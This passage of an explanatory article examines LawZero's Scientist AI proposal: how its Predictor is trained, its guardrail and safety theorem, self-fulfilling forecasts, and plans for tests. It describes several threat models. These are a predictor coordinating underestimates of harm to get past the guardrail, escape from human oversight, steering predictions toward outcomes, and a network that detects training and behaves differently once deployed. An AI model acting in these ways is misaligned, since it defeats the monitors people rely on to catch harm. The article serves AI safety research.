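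The conversion of training text described earlier, called epistemic contextualisation, separates what people wrote from what is true. Each record of a claim includes its source and date. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proved statements count as facts. A model that learns to imitate text may also pick up the aims of the people who wrote it, such as staying alive. The Predictor has to explain why people wrote the text, which doesn't require it to share their aims. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. The Predictor would learn more about the people who make these claims without necessarily coming to believe them.

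The other requirement is consequence invariance, which means that training must never reward, penalise or select a network because of what its answers would cause in the world. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes, as well as saving several versions of the network and keeping the one whose predictions turn out best after release. Selecting for future accuracy could favour a predictor that makes the world easier to predict, and Bengio points out that a world without people would be very easy to predict.

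Developers may add later observations to the dataset for a new training run. But the rule could be hard to keep over several product generations, because a company that replaces predictors whose forecasts led to bad results is also selecting predictors by their consequences.

The formal definition is a symmetry requirement. If a relabelling of future events leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, training must treat a network and its relabelled copy alike. An example of such a relabelling is swapping heads and tails in every future flip of a fair coin.

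For example, suppose a number goes up or down by 1 at each step, and publishing a forecast of an upward step makes that step more likely. If swapping up and down leaves the prior unchanged, a predictor with this symmetry that pushes the number up from 5 must push it down equally hard from −5, so it can't steer the number to 10 from every starting point. It could still steer the number to 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The exact posterior always has the symmetry, but a partly trained network usually doesn't because its errors are asymmetric, so the requirement applies to the training process and not to each network.

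### The safety bound

The designer first chooses a harmful event, H. Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of H if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. The guardrail compares the two probabilities by their log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). A rise from 1% to 2%, for instance, adds about 0.7. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of H by at least a set threshold, the system withholds it.

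A predictor is dangerous if its answers over the whole deployment, with the guardrail in place, raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. Both probabilities come from the exact posterior. For example, when A_safe is 1 and H would have a one-in-a-million chance without any answers, a predictor is dangerous if it raises that chance above about 2.7 in a million.

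The theorem is

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Randomly initialised networks can be grouped into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band. C_bad is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction of any band. If R_shell is 10^(−12) and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion at every step of training.

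The proof is short. After training, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all the bands is too. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is only algebra once you accept the limit on C_bad, and that nobody can directly compute C_bad or R_shell in practice.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee protects against anything a randomly initialised network could do only by incredible luck. The premise is harder to accept than this suggests. Most random networks are harmless because they are incompetent, but R_shell also covers the bands with very low loss, where a random network would be about as accurate as a trained one. The theorem requires dangerous networks to be rare even in those bands. Nobody can check this by sampling random networks, because practically none would have such a low loss.

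The argument also assumes that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the outcome, and that the exact posterior would be safe enough over the whole deployment. The second assumption could fail because the small risks from many answers could add up to more than A_safe. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers, but they leave the details to future work.

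### Why coordinated dishonesty should be rare

The argument for a small R_shell applies only to harms that a single mistake is unlikely to cause, such as an AI system's escape from human oversight. A predictor could cause such a harm only by underestimating harm on many questions, in ways that fit together.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot for mental health that gradually makes 100 users severely ill. Suppose this takes 100 harmful replies to each user, so the guardrail must approve 10,000 harmful replies in total. If each approval is an error that 1% of the predictors in a loss band make, and the errors are independent, the fraction of predictors that make all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000).

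Neither the theorem nor another estimate in an appendix assumes independence. For the appendix's estimate, suppose a predictor answers a million questions, 10,000 of which bear on the harm, and the vector of its errors is equally likely to point in any direction. On average, 1% of its squared error then falls on those 10,000 questions. If causing the harm requires at least 2% of the squared error to fall there, the fraction of dangerous predictors is at most about 10^(−850). But if errors on those questions add little to the training loss, they may be much larger than errors elsewhere, and the estimate no longer holds.

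A network's errors can also have a common cause. A single mistake, such as treating slow emotional pressure as harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors. If one in a million equally accurate predictors made that mistake, R_shell would be at least one in a million, however many replies the harm required. Bengio and colleagues agree that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but they expect it to be rare because it would conflict with other statements, such as paraphrases and contradictions, that the network has to evaluate consistently.

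Each underestimate also departs from the posterior, which training penalises. The penalty reaches the errors that matter only if the training questions include enough of the harm questions that the guardrail will use. Training could still favour dangerous networks by accident if they shared some feature that the training procedure responds to. C_bad is meant to limit this effect. Bengio and colleagues expect it to be small because consequence-invariant training receives no direct signal about which networks are dangerous.

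### How this differs from the 2024 bound

| | 2024 harm bound | 2026 safety bound |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The true probability that an action does harm | The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor |
| Where chance comes in | The data the agent happens to see | The starting weights and the training process |
| Who estimates the harm | An exact calculation | A trained network |
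| Standard for judging harm | The true world model | The exact posterior's average over models |
| Main premise | The true model has a prior weight above zero | Dangerous predictors are rare, and training doesn't strongly favour them |

Neither bound can replace the other. In the chemical plant example, an honest predictor would give the posterior's average risk for opening the valve, which was just under 1%. If the designer's limits allow that much risk, the predictor doesn't count as dangerous under the 2026 definition, even if the explosion model is true. The 2024 guardrail would reject the action, but its theorem gives no assurance if a trained network estimates the harm.

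### Objections that the paper answers

One objection is that a network might come to pursue a goal internally even if its training never rewarded doing so. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would still have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way, so the argument that such coordination is rare applies whatever the cause. C_bad remains in doubt, however, because training could strongly favour such networks if pursuing a goal were an efficient way to predict accurately.

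A second objection concerns eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it believes instead of what a person would say. The Predictor's hidden variables are statements in ordinary language, so people can ask about them directly. Bengio and colleagues admit that the network might also hold beliefs it can't express in words. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that the system might therefore withhold knowledge but would not lie.

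The posterior itself might also favour an explanation that involves a hidden malicious agent. The paper replies that a predictor that assigned high probability to such an agent would predict harm, so the guardrail would become more cautious. This argument works for a hypothesis that describes a malicious agent accurately, but not for the malign hypotheses discussed earlier, which make false predictions at the moment that matters. If one of them dominated the posterior, an honest predictor would repeat its low estimates of harm. This predictor would not count as dangerous under the theorem, which defines danger using the same posterior.

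### Predictions that change the outcome

People might trust an AI's election forecasts so much that they vote for whichever candidate it expects to win. A candidate's chance of winning might then be 80% if the AI announced 80%, and 30% if it announced 30%. Either forecast would be accurate, so whatever determines which one the AI announces also influences the election.

Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor could have an incentive to make its estimates come true if it takes its own influence into account. In LawZero's design, the question therefore always specifies the forecast. For example, it might ask how likely a candidate would be to win if the system announced an 80% chance. A separate program looks for a forecast that equals the probability the predictor gives when the question specifies that forecast. If the program finds several, it chooses by an explicit rule, such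 as taking the one with the lowest risk of harm.

That rule is better than a choice hidden inside a network because people can inspect it. But the system still influences the election, and the method works only if the Predictor is right about forecasts that nobody has published. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem. The July paper suggests creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

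*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, predicts that the system will have the same kind of alignment failures as an agent. It also questions how an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 design avoids the second problem because its Predictor forecasts the effects of its own answers.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* thinks LawZero distinguishes too sharply between agents and predictors. An AI that rates chess moves by quality is only a classifier, but it becomes a chess player, without any change to the network, as soon as someone plays the moves it rates highest.

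Bengio accepts that the conversion is this easy and plans to use it. A program around the Predictor, which LawZero calls a scaffold, can get estimates of how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to do harm, then use them to choose an action. LawZero responds to the objection by saying that the goals are then written in code that people can audit.

Even if the Predictor is completely honest, a scaffold that picks the best of 10,000 plans will favour those whose harm the Predictor underestimates, as in the chemical plant example. Bengio proposes joint training to address this, but the July theorem doesn't cover agents built around the Predictor. LawZero describes such agents as a direction of its current research.

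*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* mentions another published objection, that a system can't learn about causes without acting. Bengio replies that the Predictor can learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. A scaffold could also propose experiments to distinguish between theories, and the guardrail could reject the harmful experiments.

### Cost and timing

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reports that critics also worry that Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter, because the leading AI systems are advancing so fast and cost so much to match.

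Bengio expects training to cost about the same as for an ordinary model of the same size, since it uses the same network designs and raw text. He agreed with Wiblin that developing a separate, equally capable monitor would roughly double the computing cost, but thought a guardrail might need less computing because it specialises in harm. In 2025 he had told the Guardian that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Both statements can be true only if a specialised network can, with less training, understand harm as well as the agent does.

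LawZero can't afford to build an agent on the Predictor, because the agent would need about as much computation as the leading models. By April 2026 LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropists and was negotiating with governments for much more. Bengio hopes a small demonstration will persuade companies or governments to pay for a large one.

In the interview, Wiblin also explained why most safety researchers try to improve existing systems instead. If simple fixes could cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, they would reduce it by four times as much as a new design that removed the remaining 10%. Bengio answered that the two efforts are compatible, and that his would cost a fraction of what companies already spend. The comparison also depends on the simple fixes working, and Bengio doubts that they can keep up with more capable AI.

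To save time, LawZero plans to start with a rough version that probably won't meet all the theorem's conditions. Companies could add it to their existing monitors while the work continues. Another shortcut is to retrain an existing language model on contextualised data with the new objective. This would lose the guarantee, which requires training from random weights, but it could show whether the method makes a model more honest without making it less capable.

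### Proposed tests and progress so far

Bengio and colleagues suggest training many networks from different random starts, grouping them by loss, and having testers search each group for dangerous networks. Finding many in one group would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it, because the testers might have missed some. Researchers could also check whether any information available to the training procedure, such as the size of its corrections to the network, predicts which networks in a group are dangerous, since C_bad could be large if it does.

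Other tests would check whether the Predictor separates what is true from what people say is true. Researchers could ask the Predictor whether a leak was harmless and whether an operator said it was, then repeat both questions in other words and languages. Bengio also wants to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch.

In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed the 2025 proposal, the overview by Fornasiere and colleagues, and one experimental study. None of them gives results from a trained Scientist AI. The study used existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. While a model processed one sentence, the researchers masked part of its internal activity or added random noise to it. They then asked the model which sentence it was. The models often answered with perfect accuracy.

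This matters for LawZero's plans because developers sometimes use masking during training. A network that detected masking might be able to tell that it was in training, and could then answer honestly there but differently once deployed.

The July paper reports no experiments with the Predictor. According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.
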